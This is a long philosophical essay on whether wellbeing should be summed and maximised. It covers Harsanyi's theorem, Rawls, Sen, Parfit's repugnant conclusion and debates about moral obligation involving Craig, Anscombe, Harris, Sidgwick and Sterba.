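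The classical utilitarians didn't give a reason for adding up wellbeing across people. Bentham told his readers to add up the good and bad effects of an act on each person, but Greaves finds no attempt in Bentham's book to justify adding (*A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*). The best argument for it came in the 1950s from John Harsanyi, the economist who wanted to leave sadistic desires out of the calculation.

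### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's argument is about risk, and Ann and Bob can illustrate the main idea. Suppose they can have B for certain, with each of them at 5, or they can toss a coin. On heads they get A, with Ann at 10 and Bob at 2, and on tails they swap places. The toss gives each of them an even chance of 10 or 2, which is 6 on average. If a gamble is as good for a person as the wellbeing it gives them on average, the toss is better than B for both of them.

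Someone who ranks B above A, and doesn't care which person is in which position, thinks B is better than either result of the coin toss. They must therefore turn down a gamble that is better for everybody involved. The way to avoid this is to rank A above B, the order given by total wellbeing.

The general argument uses expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. According to this theory, we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that one gamble is better than another exactly when its expected utility is higher. To get a gamble's expected utility, we multiply each possible outcome's utility by its probability and add the results. For example, we can set the utility of the worst outcome for Ann at 0 and that of the best at 1. If another outcome is as good for her as an 80% chance of the best and a 20% chance of the worst, its utility for her is 0.8.

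Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give an accessible version of the theorem. It has three premises:

1. For each person i, the ranking of gambles by how good they are for i obeys expected utility theory. A utility function uᵢ represents this ranking.
2. The ranking of gambles by how good they are overall also obeys expected utility theory. A function V represents it.
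3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this the ex ante Pareto condition, because it applies before anyone knows how the gamble will turn out.

The conclusion is that the overall value of an outcome x is a weighted sum of its utilities for the n people involved:

V(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x)

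For two people the proof is short. Write V(a, b) for the overall value when Ann's utility is a and Bob's is b, and set V(0, 0) at 0. Compare two coin tosses. One gives (a, b) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The other gives (a, 0) on heads and (0, b) on tails. Ann has an even chance of a or 0 in both tosses, and Bob has an even chance of b or 0 in both, so the tosses are equally good for each of them. By the Pareto condition they are equally good overall:

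½V(a, b) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, b)

Since V(0, 0) is 0, it follows that V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b). And a utility of a is, by definition, as good for Ann as a probability a of her best outcome and otherwise her worst. Bob stays at 0 throughout, so V(a, 0) is a times V(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Bob, which gives:

V(a, b) = a × V(1, 0) + b × V(0, 1)

The fixed numbers V(1, 0) and V(0, 1) are Ann's and Bob's weights. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2018) explains that every weight is positive if we assume the strong Pareto condition, under which a change is always an improvement when one person gains and nobody loses.

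So far, Ann's weight could be a hundred times Bob's. To get equal weights, we need a principle of impartiality, on which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of wellbeing. Ann at 10 and Bob at 2 is then as good as Bob at 10 and Ann at 2. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that this lets us measure everybody's utility on one scale and add the results. The principle makes sense only if we can compare one person's wellbeing with another's, but humanists who believe that each person has equal worth should find it easy to accept.

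*Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* argues that the theorem's assumptions are very much open to debate, but that its conclusion undoubtedly follows from them. The theorem is also only about which outcomes are better, so we need a separate argument to show that we have a duty to bring about the best one.

### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

Harsanyi had another argument, first published in 1953. In it, you choose between A and B without knowing whether you will be Ann or Bob, with an equal chance of being either. You will take on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. Harsanyi thought your choice would match an impartial moral judgement, because you can't favour yourself without knowing which person you will be.

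Suppose you have an equal chance of being anyone in a society. In outcome A, you have an even chance of a utility of 10 or 2, which averages 6, and in outcome B you are sure of 5. With n people, your expected utility is the sum of everyone's utilities divided by n. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes Harsanyi's description of this result as "the arithmetical mean of the utilities of all individuals in the society". If the number of people is fixed, the outcome with the highest mean utility also has the highest total.

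John Rawls made this thought experiment famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he called it the veil of ignorance, but he reached a different conclusion. His choosers don't know how likely they are to end up in any given position. He argued that they would play safe and pick the society whose worst-off members do best, which favours B. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call his grounds for ruling out probabilities "spurious". His rule is extreme, since it also favours B over an outcome in which Ann has 1,000 and Bob 4.9.

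But a person could be much less cautious than Rawls and still choose B. A life at 2 might be very bad, and a sensible person might prefer a certain 5 to a gamble with an even chance of 2. Harsanyi's arguments favour A only if we shouldn't be cautious in this way.

### Is a fair chance worth anything?

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that Harsanyi's theorem leaves out fairness. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally. In *Randomization and Fairness Axioms and Objections*, Segal assigns a utility of 1 to a patient who gets the kidney and 0 to one who doesn't. The total is 1 whether the doctor gives it to Ann or to Bob. If the doctor tosses a coin, each patient has an expected utility of ½, and the total is again 1. On Harsanyi's theorem, tossing the coin is therefore no better than giving the kidney to Ann. Many people think the coin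 toss is better because it gives Bob a chance.

If they are right, overall value doesn't obey expected utility theory, which implies that a gamble between two equally good outcomes is as good as either one. Defenders of Harsanyi usually answer that we have described the outcomes in too little detail, because losing a fair draw is different from being passed over. If being passed over lowers Bob's wellbeing by 0.2, giving the kidney straight to Ann produces only 0.8, so the coin toss is better.

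This reply rescues the theorem, but it commits the maximiser to the view that things a person never experiences can make his life worse. Bob may never learn how the doctor chose, and then his experience is the same with or without a coin toss, so the unfairness can count as a loss to him only on that view. Harris doesn't accept it. He could still say that doctors who don't toss coins will favour their friends, which is a good reason for a hospital to require fair procedures, but it doesn't make the toss better when the doctor has no favourites.

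### Do the numbers measure wellbeing?

The economist Amartya Sen raised a more damaging objection. Harsanyi's utilities come from comparing gambles, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that they measure how much wellbeing a life contains. Suppose Ann's life at 10 has twice as much wellbeing as her life at 5. A guaranteed 5 could still be better for her than an even chance of 10 or 0. If it makes sense to be cautious with one's own wellbeing, each extra unit of wellbeing adds less utility than the one before. Adding utilities then gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism.

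Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this by supposing that utility is the square root of wellbeing. Two people at 5 then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one at 10 and one at 0 have about 3.2, although total wellbeing is the same. This formula is only mildly cautious and still ranks A above B, by 4.58 to 4.47. They also mention the formula 1 − e^(−w), where w is wellbeing and e is about 2.718, which is far more cautious and ranks B above A, by 1.99 to 1.86. Both formulas are consistent with all of Harsanyi's premises, as is using wellbeing itself as utility.

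To get from the theorem to utilitarianism, we need to assume that a gamble is as good for a person as the wellbeing it gives them on average. The coin toss between Ann and Bob relied on this assumption too. But it implies that someone with a good life should be indifferent between keeping it and an even chance of doubling its wellbeing or losing all of it, which is hard to believe. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence. Harsanyi's premises and impartiality together imply that one attitude to risk is right for everybody, and risk neutrality seems the least arbitrary because it favours neither caution nor risk-taking. This is a reason, though not a very strong one, to prefer neutrality if we must choose a single attitude.

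Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, by denying that Sen has an independent quantity in mind. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain her idea with boxes in a warehouse. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through the door, but "twice as big" could mean twice the height, twice the surface or twice the volume. Similarly, we may know that one life is better than another even if there is no fact about how much better it is. If so, comparing gambles is a reasonable way to give "twice as much wellbeing" a meaning, and Sen's objection is mostly about words. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) also defend Harsanyi, by adding assumptions to the theorem until its conclusion can be read as utilitarian.

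Health economists sometimes fix the scale another way, by asking how many years in a given state would be as good as one year in good health. If the answer is four, each year in that state counts as a quarter of a year in good health. This method assumes that every extra year adds the same amount to a life, and it may give different numbers from the method that uses gambles.

Harris thinks the difficulty of measuring wellbeing doesn't affect his view. In an email reproduced in *Harris responds to Blackford* (Why Evolution Is True, 2011), he points out that nobody can discover how many breaths he took last Tuesday, although there is a correct answer, somewhere between 5 and 5 million. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that what we can't measure doesn't exist. But we already know what counts as one breath, whereas if Greaves is right, we have to choose a unit of wellbeing before "how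 much better?" has an answer, and a different choice could put B ahead of A.

Harsanyi also used an argument without gambles that the economist Marcus Fleming had published in 1952. Its main premise is that if two outcomes differ only in how they affect two people, everyone else's situation makes no difference to which is better. It again follows that value is a sum, but it could be a sum of something other than wellbeing. An egalitarian will also reject the premise, because whether it is better to help Ann or Bob might depend on how each compares with their neighbours.

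Harsanyi did far more than Bentham or Mill to justify adding up wellbeing. But a maximiser who uses his theorem has to choose how to measure it. If we define amounts of wellbeing by people's preferences between gambles, the sum follows from his premises, and the amounts already reflect our attitudes to risk. If we measure wellbeing some other way, for example by how intense a pleasure is, the theorem doesn't support maximising the total.

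### Killing one to save five

A surgeon has five patients who each need a different organ to survive. A healthy visitor has organs that match all five. If the surgeon kills him and transplants his organs, five people live and one dies. Total wellbeing will then be higher, assuming all six lives are about equally good. Nearly everyone thinks the surgeon must not do it. The usual explanation is that the visitor has a right not to be killed, which limits what we may do to him for other people's benefit.

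The veil of ignorance makes this case harder. Suppose six people know that five of them will need organs and one will be healthy, but not which one. Each has a 5 in 6 chance of dying if surgeons never kill, but only a 1 in 6 chance if surgeons kill the healthy one, so all six would be safer if surgeons kill. In 1975 the British philosopher John Harris (not Sam Harris) described a "survival lottery" that would select healthy people at random and use their organs to save others. According to Leiman, who rejects the scheme, its supporters argue that a doctor who lets a patient die without treatment has killed that patient "as sure as shooting". Anyone who thinks that killing is worse than letting die will deny this.

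Maximisers usually reply that the calculation leaves out most of the consequences. People would stop going to hospital, and surgeons would make mistakes and cover them up. In his 2011 email, Sam Harris applies the same reasoning to the man on the footbridge. If pushing someone to his death is bound to affect us much more than pulling a lever, he argues, those effects count too. Pinker similarly defends rights as firm limits that make people happier when nobody is allowed to cross them.

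This is a better defence of rights than critics tend to admit. It explains why a maximiser would want hospitals and courts to enforce a ban on killing patients without exception, since the people who asked for exceptions would often be wrong or dishonest. But it makes the ban a means to happiness, so if a surgeon could be certain that nobody would find out, the axiom would require the killing. The axiom's defenders can answer that we learned our horror of killing in a world without such certainty, so we shouldn't trust it in this case. That may explain some of the horror, but the visitor's complaint seems to be about what the surgeon did to him, and it would be the same if no other patient ever heard of it.

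### Separate lives

Rawls thought that utilitarians treat a society as if it were one person. If you let a dentist drill your tooth, you suffer now and benefit later, but when Bob suffers so that Ann can benefit, he gets nothing in return. He loses 3 and she gains 5 in the move from B to A, so the total rises by 2, but nobody is 2 better off. Sidgwick seems to miss this difference when he compares benevolence with prudence, since the moments of one life all belong to the same person.

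Any plausible version of the objection must sometimes allow one person to lose so that others gain more. A speed limit of 10 miles an hour would save many lives, but hardly anyone wants one on motorways. A lifeboat that can reach either five people or one should go to the five. If nobody could ever be made to lose, any individual could veto a policy that made them worse off. Harsanyi's theorem adds up wellbeing without merging people into one. Ann and Bob have separate utility scales, and the sum follows partly from the requirement to prefer whatever is better for both of them.

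Rawls's point is stronger when the person who loses is already worse off. Bob could fairly ask why he should live at 2 so that Ann can have 10 instead of 5, and "because the total is higher" is a weak answer. But this is a reason to give Bob's losses more weight, and a view that does so still adds gains and losses across separate lives.

### The utility monster

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a creature that always gains more wellbeing from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. A maximiser would have to give this "utility monster" everything, leaving the rest of us in misery.

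The wellbeing axiom as it stands would exclude the monster because it isn't human, but a humanist who counts all sentient creatures can't exclude it on that ground. A better reply is that no such creature exists, and we can't really imagine a life so good that it outweighs millions of others. Nebel also thinks the argument needs more than Harsanyi's premises, such as the assumption that utility has no upper limit. If there is a limit to how well a single life can go, the monster will reach it, and we can give what remains to everyone else.

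Sen described a more realistic case, in which a disabled person gets half as much wellbeing from any given income as a healthy person does. A maximiser dividing money between them will give the disabled person less, because the healthy person benefits more from it, even though the disabled person would be worse off on equal incomes. A wheelchair or a carer often improves a life enormously, and then the maximiser will pay for it. But where the extra help does only a little good, the maximiser will give the money to the person who already has the better life.

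### How much must one person give?

Harris's birthday present shows how much the axiom could require. If he must send the money to the girl in desperate need, the same reasoning applies to the money for his next meal out and his next holiday. He could stop only when giving more would take as much wellbeing from him and his family as it gave to others.

Peter Singer argues that ignoring an appeal from a charity such as UNICEF is like walking past a child drowning in a shallow pond to avoid ruining your shoes. Harris thinks this comparison leaves out some of the consequences. He argues that only a very callous person could watch a child drown to save a pair of shoes, and that a society full of such people would be terrible to live in, whereas decent people throw away charity appeals. He also wonders whether rich countries would still produce the wealth that poor ones need if everybody stopped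 buying luxuries.

These points explain why we would think worse of the man at the pond, but the child who dies far away loses just as much. And one father's decision not to buy a toy would not noticeably affect the economy of the developed world.

Harris also replies that the moral landscape may have many equally high peaks. On one, people might be completely impartial, and on another they might favour their own children within limits while their institutions took care of everyone else's. He recommends an "enlightened selfishness" of the second sort. The best societies may well work that way, but Harris is shopping in a world where institutions have not taken care of the other girl, and the axiom applies to what he does in that world.

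Harris gives a better case in the same talk. Suppose a button by the till would cure a distant girl of cancer without requiring any sacrifice from anyone. A father who bought the present and refused to press the button would be monstrous, and Harris says we can judge him only by "an implicit notion of global well-being". Almost everybody will agree that the father should press the button, but the case supports only a duty not to pass up a great good when it requires no sacrifice. Someone can accept that duty and still deny that we must keep giving until giving more would hurt us as much as it helps others.

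In his review of Harris's book, Blackford observes that no actual moral system requires people to maximise global wellbeing. Moral systems forbid some acts, require others, and leave the rest to us. He imagines a woman, Alice, who rejects an option that would produce slightly more wellbeing overall because it would cause one of her children considerable suffering. By everyday standards she has done nothing wrong. Harris suspects that people just "want it to be easy to be good", and he has a point, since moral codes that permitted slavery were also very convenient for the people who followed them. But a humanist who asks Alice to sacrifice her child's interests needs to be more certain of the duty to maximise than Alice is of her duty to her child.

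### How many people should there be?

Harsanyi's theorem applies only when the number of people is fixed, as it has been so far, but a maximiser also needs a view about adding new people. Here, 0 now stands for a life that is no better and no worse for a person than not existing. A small world might have 10 billion people, all with wonderful lives at level 100, while a crowded world has 1.1 trillion people at level 1, whose lives are barely worth living. Total wellbeing is 1 trillion in the small world and 1.1 trillion in the crowded one, so anyone who wants the greatest total must prefer the crowded world. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion in *Reasons and Persons*.

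Maximising average wellbeing would favour the small world, where the average is 100, over the crowded one, where it is 1. But if everyone alive were in torment at −100, creating more people in slightly milder torment, at −90, would also raise the average, and few people would call that an improvement.

Parfit also found an argument for the repugnant conclusion that doesn't assume total wellbeing is what matters. It starts with the 10 billion people at 100 and adds another 10 billion at 40, whose lives are well worth living and who take nothing from anyone else. This doesn't seem to make things worse. If we could then bring everybody to 75, the average would rise from 70 to 75 and the inequality would disappear, which seems better. There would now be twice as many people, each worse off than the original 10 billion were. If we keep repeating the two steps, we can end with an enormous population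 whose lives are barely worth living. To avoid this, we have to reject a step that seemed harmless, or deny that a series of improvements must end with something better than it started with.

Some utilitarians therefore accept the repugnant conclusion. They argue that we can't grasp how large a trillion is, and that we picture lives at level 1 as worse than they are. Harris instead compares Parfit's puzzles to Zeno's paradoxes. Zeno argued that nobody can cross a room, because they would first have to go half the way, then half of what was left, and so on for ever. People knew they could cross a room long before mathematicians explained how an infinite series can have a finite sum. Harris thinks we can be just as sure that the greatest happiness is better than the worst misery for everyone, even if nobody solves Parfit's puzzles.

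He is right about that, and the repugnant conclusion is no reason to doubt that some lives and some worlds are better than others. But we knew that Zeno had gone wrong because we could see people moving. If we are equally sure that the crowded world is worse, the mistake may be to maximise the total. We can't rank the small world and the crowded one from Harris's certainty about the two extremes, just as we couldn't choose between A and B by agreeing that W is the worst outcome.

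### Weaker verbs

A humanist who finds these results unacceptable can keep wellbeing as the goal and replace "maximise" with something weaker. The table compares three alternatives with maximising the total. It sets "enough" at level 4 and leaves out long-term side effects.

| Aim | A or B? | Small or crowded world? | Is the birthday present wrong? | May the surgeon kill the visitor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
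| Maximise the total | A | Crowded | Yes, if the money does more good elsewhere | He must |
| Improve people's lives | Either | Either | No | Yes |
| Give priority to the worse off | B, if the priority is strong | Crowded | Yes, even more clearly | He must |
| Secure enough for as many as possible | B | Small | Yes, if the money would give someone enough | He must |

A requirement only to improve people's lives fits how humanist declarations talk about wellbeing, but it is too easy to satisfy. It lets Harris buy his present, and it counts moving from W to either A or B as doing well. Someone who saves one person when they could save a hundred with exactly the same effort also meets it. We could add that nobody may pass up an improvement that requires no extra sacrifice, which the cancer button supports. But we would still have no guidance when helping more people does require a sacrifice,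 which is when we most need it.

Giving priority to the worse off still lets us compare outcomes on a single scale, and it does more for Sen's disabled person. But we have to decide how much priority to give, and the square-root and exponential formulas rank A and B differently. Priority can also require us to turn down the coin toss that was better for both Ann and Bob, unless it is reasonable for them to be cautious about their own lives. And it makes it harder to deny that the crowded world is better, because taking square roots lowers the small world's score to 100 billion but leaves the crowded world's at 1.1 trillion.

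Securing enough for everyone is closest to the American manifesto's hope that as many people as possible can enjoy a good life. It also resembles what Blackford thinks we can reasonably want from a moral system, including less suffering, personal security, cooperation and freedom to live as we wish. On this view, the crowded world's size doesn't count in its favour, because nobody there has enough. Our duties to others would also end once everybody had enough. But if we count only how many people reach level 4, raising Bob from 3.9 to 4 matters and raising him from 0 to 3.9 doesn't. We can fix this by counting how far people fall short, but we still have to explain why improving a life stops mattering at 4 and not at 6.

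None of these aims rules out the surgeon killing one healthy visitor to save five dying patients. The patients are worse off than the visitor and further from having enough, and saving them improves more lives than it ends. A humanist who thinks the killing would be wrong even if it stayed secret for ever needs a limit on what we may do to people, whichever aim replaces maximising.

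## From "good" to "ought": why anyone would be bound by the axiom

Suppose we agreed on what wellbeing is and how to add it up, so that we could always tell which of two actions would do more good. Under the wellbeing axiom, we also ought to choose the better action, but a ranking of outcomes doesn't explain why we ought to.

Suppose Ruth has just received a large pay rise. Portmore, an American philosopher who discusses a similar case, thinks that someone in her position has most moral reason to give the extra money to effective charities and most self-interested reason to spend it on luxuries. Does Ruth have a duty to give the money away? If she does, does she have good enough reason to do her duty when she could have a new kitchen instead? And will any of this move her to give?

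These questions can have different answers. A conscript has a legal duty to report for service, but he may have better reason to leave the country. Many people know they have good reason to see a dentist and still don't go.

Having reason to do something also differs from being rational in doing it. In *From Rationality to Equality*, a review of a book by the American philosopher James Sterba, Russell (2013) imagines a man with overwhelming evidence that a pill will save his life. But a doctor who wants him dead has faked the evidence, and the pill will kill him. It is rational for him to take the pill, but he has most reason not to. Russell thinks that people who ask "Why be moral?" want to know whether there is always most reason to do what morality requires.

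Arguments about God and morality often confuse these questions. "Without God, why would anybody behave well?" is a question about motives, which we could answer by watching how unbelievers behave. The threat of hell might get Ruth to give her money away, but so might a blackmailer's threat, and a blackmailer can't give her a duty to pay him.

### Does a duty need someone to impose it?

In their Notre Dame debate, Craig and Harris disagreed about duty as well as value. Craig argued that even if flourishing is good, an atheist can't explain why anyone is obliged to promote it:

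1. Moral obligations and prohibitions arise from the commands of a competent authority.
2. If God does not exist, no authority is competent to issue moral commands.
3. So if God does not exist, nobody has any moral duties, including a duty to promote flourishing.

Craig gave the example of being told to pull over. If a policeman tells you to, you are legally obliged to stop because of who he is, but you aren't if a stranger does. Harris had said that if we have a moral duty to do anything, it is to avoid the worst possible misery for everyone. Craig replied, fairly, that everything depends on whether we have any moral duties in the first place.

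Craig also pointed out that a lion that kills a zebra doesn't murder it, and that on an atheist's view humans are animals too. But adult humans, unlike lions, can consider reasons for and against what they do, and that difference would exist with or without God.

The claim that duties arise from commands fits the law well but morality less well. If you borrow your neighbour's ladder and promise to return it on Sunday, you seem to have a duty to do so although nobody has ordered you to. Even the policeman has a right to direct traffic only because he enforces laws that we have good reason to obey. An officer of an occupying army may lack that right even though he has a uniform and a gun.

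The same is true of any authority. A command to obey all my commands gives you no duty unless you already had a reason to obey me. A theist can say we should obey God because God is perfectly good, or because we owe God our existence. But then goodness or gratitude produces at least one duty without a command, the duty to obey, and a humanist can ask why another person's suffering couldn't also produce one. This removes Craig's reason for thinking an atheist can have no duties at all, though it doesn't refute divine command theory, the view that moral duties consist in what God commands.

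Harrison (2025), in *Why Ethics Requires a God and Is Safer from Evolutionary Debunking Threats*, goes further than Craig and argues that all reasons for acting depend on a god of some sort. This would avoid treating moral duty as a special case, but it means that without a god, Ruth would have no reason to take her hand off a hot stove. That is harder to believe than the claim that she would have no duties.

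Craig's second argument relied on the principle that "ought" implies "can". If somebody shoves you into another person, you aren't to blame, because you couldn't help it. Harris believes that earlier causes determine all our actions and that nobody has free will, so Craig concluded that on Harris's view nobody can have a duty to do anything. This is a difficulty for Harris, but not for humanists in general. Many philosophers think that people act freely when they act on their own decisions without compulsion, even if those decisions have causes. Harris rejects that view, but the wellbeing axiom gives other humanists no reason to reject it.

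### Anscombe and the missing lawgiver

Craig thinks that without God it would be false that anyone has moral duties. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a Catholic, made a more radical claim in her 1958 essay "Modern Moral Philosophy". According to Weltman's (2022) summary, *G. E. M. Anscombe's "Modern Moral Philosophy"*, she argued that without God, claims about what we morally ought to do make no sense.

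Anscombe's argument was partly historical. First Things' *Divine Authority* explains that she traced moral obligation to a "law conception of ethics" with roots in Judaism and Christianity. To be morally obliged was to be under God's law, much as a citizen is under the law of the land. Modern philosophers stopped believing in the lawgiver but kept speaking of obligation. Anscombe compared this to a society that had abolished and forgotten its criminal courts but still called some people "criminals". The word would keep its emotional force, and someone might even think it expressed a special feeling, but nobody could say what it meant.

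Anscombe recommended that secular philosophers give up the special moral "ought" and return to an ordinary one. We say that an engine ought to have oil, meaning that it needs oil to run well. According to McPherson's *Moral Absolutes and Neo-Aristotelian Ethical Naturalism*, she wanted a similar "ought" for people, based on what they need to flourish, with virtues such as justice and courage at the centre.

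This rests ethics on flourishing, which a humanist might find attractive, but it doesn't support the wellbeing axiom. Even if Ruth needs to be generous to live well as a human being, it doesn't follow that she needs to maximise everybody's wellbeing. Anscombe herself attacked philosophers who judged acts only by their consequences, because they would not rule out any act absolutely.

Lowder (2025), in *Is Divine Law Indispensable to Moral Obligation?*, reconstructs Anscombe's case as a formal argument and raises eight objections to it. Some question whether the argument is intelligible, others say it is inconsistent, and the rest say its claims are improbable. The paper appeared in *Is an Ethics without God Possible?*, a special issue of the journal Religions edited by Sterba. Lowder concludes that obligation makes sense without God, and that Anscombe's remedy has the same defects she found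 in secular ethics. This last charge has some merit, because if Ruth doesn't care about being a fine example of a human being, she can ask why she ought to be one, just as she can ask why she ought to maximise wellbeing.

The journal also published the reviewers' comments on Lowder's draft, which quote one of his weaker arguments. In an example from the atheist philosopher Erik Wielenberg, you could save a baby from torture by lifting a finger. Lowder wrote that the duty to do so comes with a sanction even if there is no God, because nearly anyone who did nothing would feel overwhelming guilt. A reviewer objected that guilt doesn't seem to be a penalty. Guilt is also a poor basis for the duty, since a person incapable of feeling it would then have no duty to help the baby.

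The same reviewer pressed Lowder on the difference between hypothetical and categorical imperatives. A hypothetical imperative applies to you only if you want something. For example, "Go to the café" applies only if you want coffee. A categorical imperative applies whatever you want. Lowder's draft suggested that whether morality needs categorical imperatives depends partly on how we define morality. The reviewer thought the question was substantive, and for the wellbeing axiom it surely is. If the axiom applied only to people who already wanted to maximise wellbeing, Ruth could be exempt simply because she wanted the kitchen more than that.

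A simpler reply to Anscombe is that she assumes an act must break a law to be wrong, which secular philosophers dispute. Her example, "criminal", would lose its sense if all law disappeared, because nobody can be a criminal without a law to break. But that doesn't show that "wrong" depends on law in the same way. People also regularly keep using words after abandoning the beliefs that produced them. We still call a flood a disaster, although the word once implied an unlucky star. Anscombe was right, though, to ask for an explanation. A humanist who says that Ruth is obliged to give should be able to say what that adds to the claim that giving would be better.

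### Harris on doing without "should"

Harris answers that "ought" adds nothing to "good". In *Clarifying the Moral Landscape*, he writes that "there need be no imperative to be good", just as there is none to be smart or sane. In his view, people can be wrong about what is good for them and for everybody else, but they have no more obligation to correct that mistake than to learn what π is. He gives a history of the moral "ought" much like Anscombe's, blaming the influence of Abrahamic religion for our habit of treating ethics as a set of instructions.

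For Harris, "should" only marks some states as better than others. "You shouldn't lie" means the same as "Lying needlessly complicates people's lives, destroys reputations, and undermines trust". Saying that someone should press a button that would make everyone on earth more creative, compassionate and fulfilled means that pressing it would do a lot of good and no harm. Harris adds that a person who declined to press it would reveal something unflattering about himself.

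Harris's translation of "You shouldn't lie" works only because of the word "needlessly", which already implies that the liar had no good enough reason. His argument that "we should avoid it" adds nothing to "pointless misery" depends on "pointless" in the same way, since misery is pointless only if nothing justifies it. Without those words, a con man could accept the whole description of what lying does and still reject the conclusion that he shouldn't lie.

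Harris could drop the claim about meaning and keep the proposal to rank actions from better to worse, without saying anything about duty. Philosophers call this scalar utilitarianism, and the American philosopher Alastair Norcross has defended it at length. Unlike the wellbeing axiom, it avoids the complaint that morality is too demanding, because Ruth acts better the more she gives, but there is no amount below which she has done wrong.

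But most humanists probably want an ethics that includes duties. Suppose Ruth lends her brother £500 and he spends it on a holiday. She will think he owes her the money, not merely that the world would be slightly better if she had it back. Even if his holiday raised total wellbeing, she would still have a complaint. Humanist campaigns rely on the same idea. When a government jails someone for blasphemy, humanists say it has violated that person's rights, and a right is a claim that other people have a duty to respect. The 2022 declaration refers explicitly to a duty of care.

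Harris may want this too. In a passage that Harris's book quotes and Craig read out at Notre Dame, the anthropologist Donald Symons wrote that if only one person in the world mutilated a little girl, "the only question would be how severely that person should be punished". If Harris agrees, he could defend punishment as a way to prevent further harm. But we normally punish people for failing to do what they had to do, and a ranking of outcomes doesn't explain why we shouldn't punish an innocent person when that would prevent just as much harm.

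Harris's proposal also concedes a great deal to the religious critic. Craig concluded that atheists have no basis for moral duties, and Harris replies that they don't need any. A humanist who agrees with Harris can still hold that only wellbeing matters in itself (the middle reading of the axiom), but can no longer claim that we are obliged to maximise it.

### Prudence against benevolence

Harris's button benefits everyone, including the person who presses it, so it doesn't show whether people are bound to promote wellbeing when doing so leaves them worse off. Ruth will lose her kitchen, and an egoist will tell her to keep the money and look after herself.

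Some egoists are humanists in the broad sense of rejecting the supernatural. New Ideal's *Debunking the Supernaturalism That Haunts Secular Ethics* argues that people who reject God for lack of evidence should be equally sceptical of the morality of impartiality. The essay comes from the Ayn Rand Institute, which promotes the ideas of Rand, a novelist who defended selfishness as a virtue. To answer its argument, an impartial humanist needs a stronger objection to selfishness than that it is unpleasant.

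Harris replies that selfish people often don't know what they are missing. He thinks the best possible world for him is very likely to be nearly the best for everyone else, and asks whether anyone thinks he would be happier drinking "the tears of the damned". He probably wouldn't be. But Ruth is choosing what to do with her pay rise, not which world to live in. Whatever she decides, the world around her will stay much as it is, and she could enjoy living among generous people without being one of them.

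Sidgwick found it self-evident that he should regard another person's good as much as his own. He also found it reasonable to take a special interest in his own life, since it was the only one he would live. As long as honesty and kindness benefit the person who practises them, that person can satisfy both demands. When they don't, reason supports two incompatible answers and provides no way to choose between them. Sidgwick called this the dualism of practical reason and, as van der Merwe reports, considered it "the profoundest problem of ethics".

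He recognised that a God who rewarded benevolence after death would remove the conflict, but he didn't think ethics alone could show that such a God exists. Even if one does, the reward would give Ruth a self-interested reason to be generous without explaining why generosity was her duty.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer have tried to break Sidgwick's tie. They first consider whether selfish people are mistaken about their own interests, and Singer cites research suggesting that kind people lead happier lives. If that were always true, Ruth's kitchen would be a bad choice even for her. But, as van der Merwe notes, they admit that self-interest and the interests of others often conflict.

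In a 2012 article, they therefore argued that we should trust the case for self-interest less than the case for benevolence. Natural selection would have given us a strong conviction that it is rational to favour ourselves, whether or not it is. They thought it much harder to explain in that way why careful thinkers also come to believe that a distant stranger's good matters as much as their own. If an evolutionary explanation discredits the first belief and there is none for the second, the conflict is resolved in favour of benevolence.

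This would give the axiom's defender almost everything he needs, because it makes reason impartial. But natural selection explains our devotion to our children at least as well as it explains our selfishness, so anyone who uses the argument against Ruth's kitchen should also use it against her paying for her daughter's piano lessons. De Lazari-Radek and Singer are willing to accept conclusions of that kind. Other humanists may think we have more reason to doubt the argument than to doubt a parent's special concern for a child.

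### Does egoism beg the question?

James Sterba tries to refute the egoist without relying on evolution or on what makes people happy. To beg the question is to assume what you are supposed to prove, and Sterba argues that egoists do this and moral people don't. Russell sets out his argument in five steps:

1. There are egoistic and altruistic reasons for acting.
2. It would beg the question to hold that egoistic reasons always take priority, and equally to hold that altruistic reasons always do.
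3. We should not beg the question.
4. To avoid it, we have to let high-ranking reasons of each kind outweigh low-ranking reasons of the other kind.
5. So an important altruistic reason outweighs a trivial egoistic one, and an important egoistic reason outweighs a trivial altruistic one.

Sterba identifies morality with this kind of compromise. Ruth's wish for a new kitchen is a low-ranking reason, and another person's need for life-saving medicine is a high-ranking one, so rationality requires her to give. If she needed the money for a heart operation, she could keep it, even if it could otherwise pay for a concert that some strangers would enjoy.

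Russell tests the argument by applying its form to two bigots. A racist thinks that being white is a reason to hire someone, and a sexist thinks that being male is. Each could accuse the other of begging the question, and they could agree that strong racist reasons should outweigh weak sexist ones, and vice versa. Nobody else should accept their compromise, because neither had a good reason to begin with. So a fair compromise between egoists and altruists proves nothing unless there are both egoistic and altruistic reasons.

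Russell thinks particular cases show that there are altruistic reasons. Everyone obviously has a reason to save a drowning child if they easily can, he argues, and nothing comparable supports the racist or the sexist. He also uses cases against an egoist who admits that altruistic reasons exist but counts them only when self-interest favours neither option. Surely, he argues, there is more reason to give your drink to a child who needs it to escape an agonising death than to enjoy it yourself.

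Russell thinks the argument is good with this support, but it now depends mostly on the cases. If it is obvious that the child's agony outweighs your drink, we can reject egoism without mentioning question-begging, and an egoist who doesn't find it obvious is wrong rather than inconsistent. The argument also leaves out the possibility, which many people find natural, that strangers' needs make it reasonable for Ruth to give up her kitchen without making it unreasonable for her to keep it.

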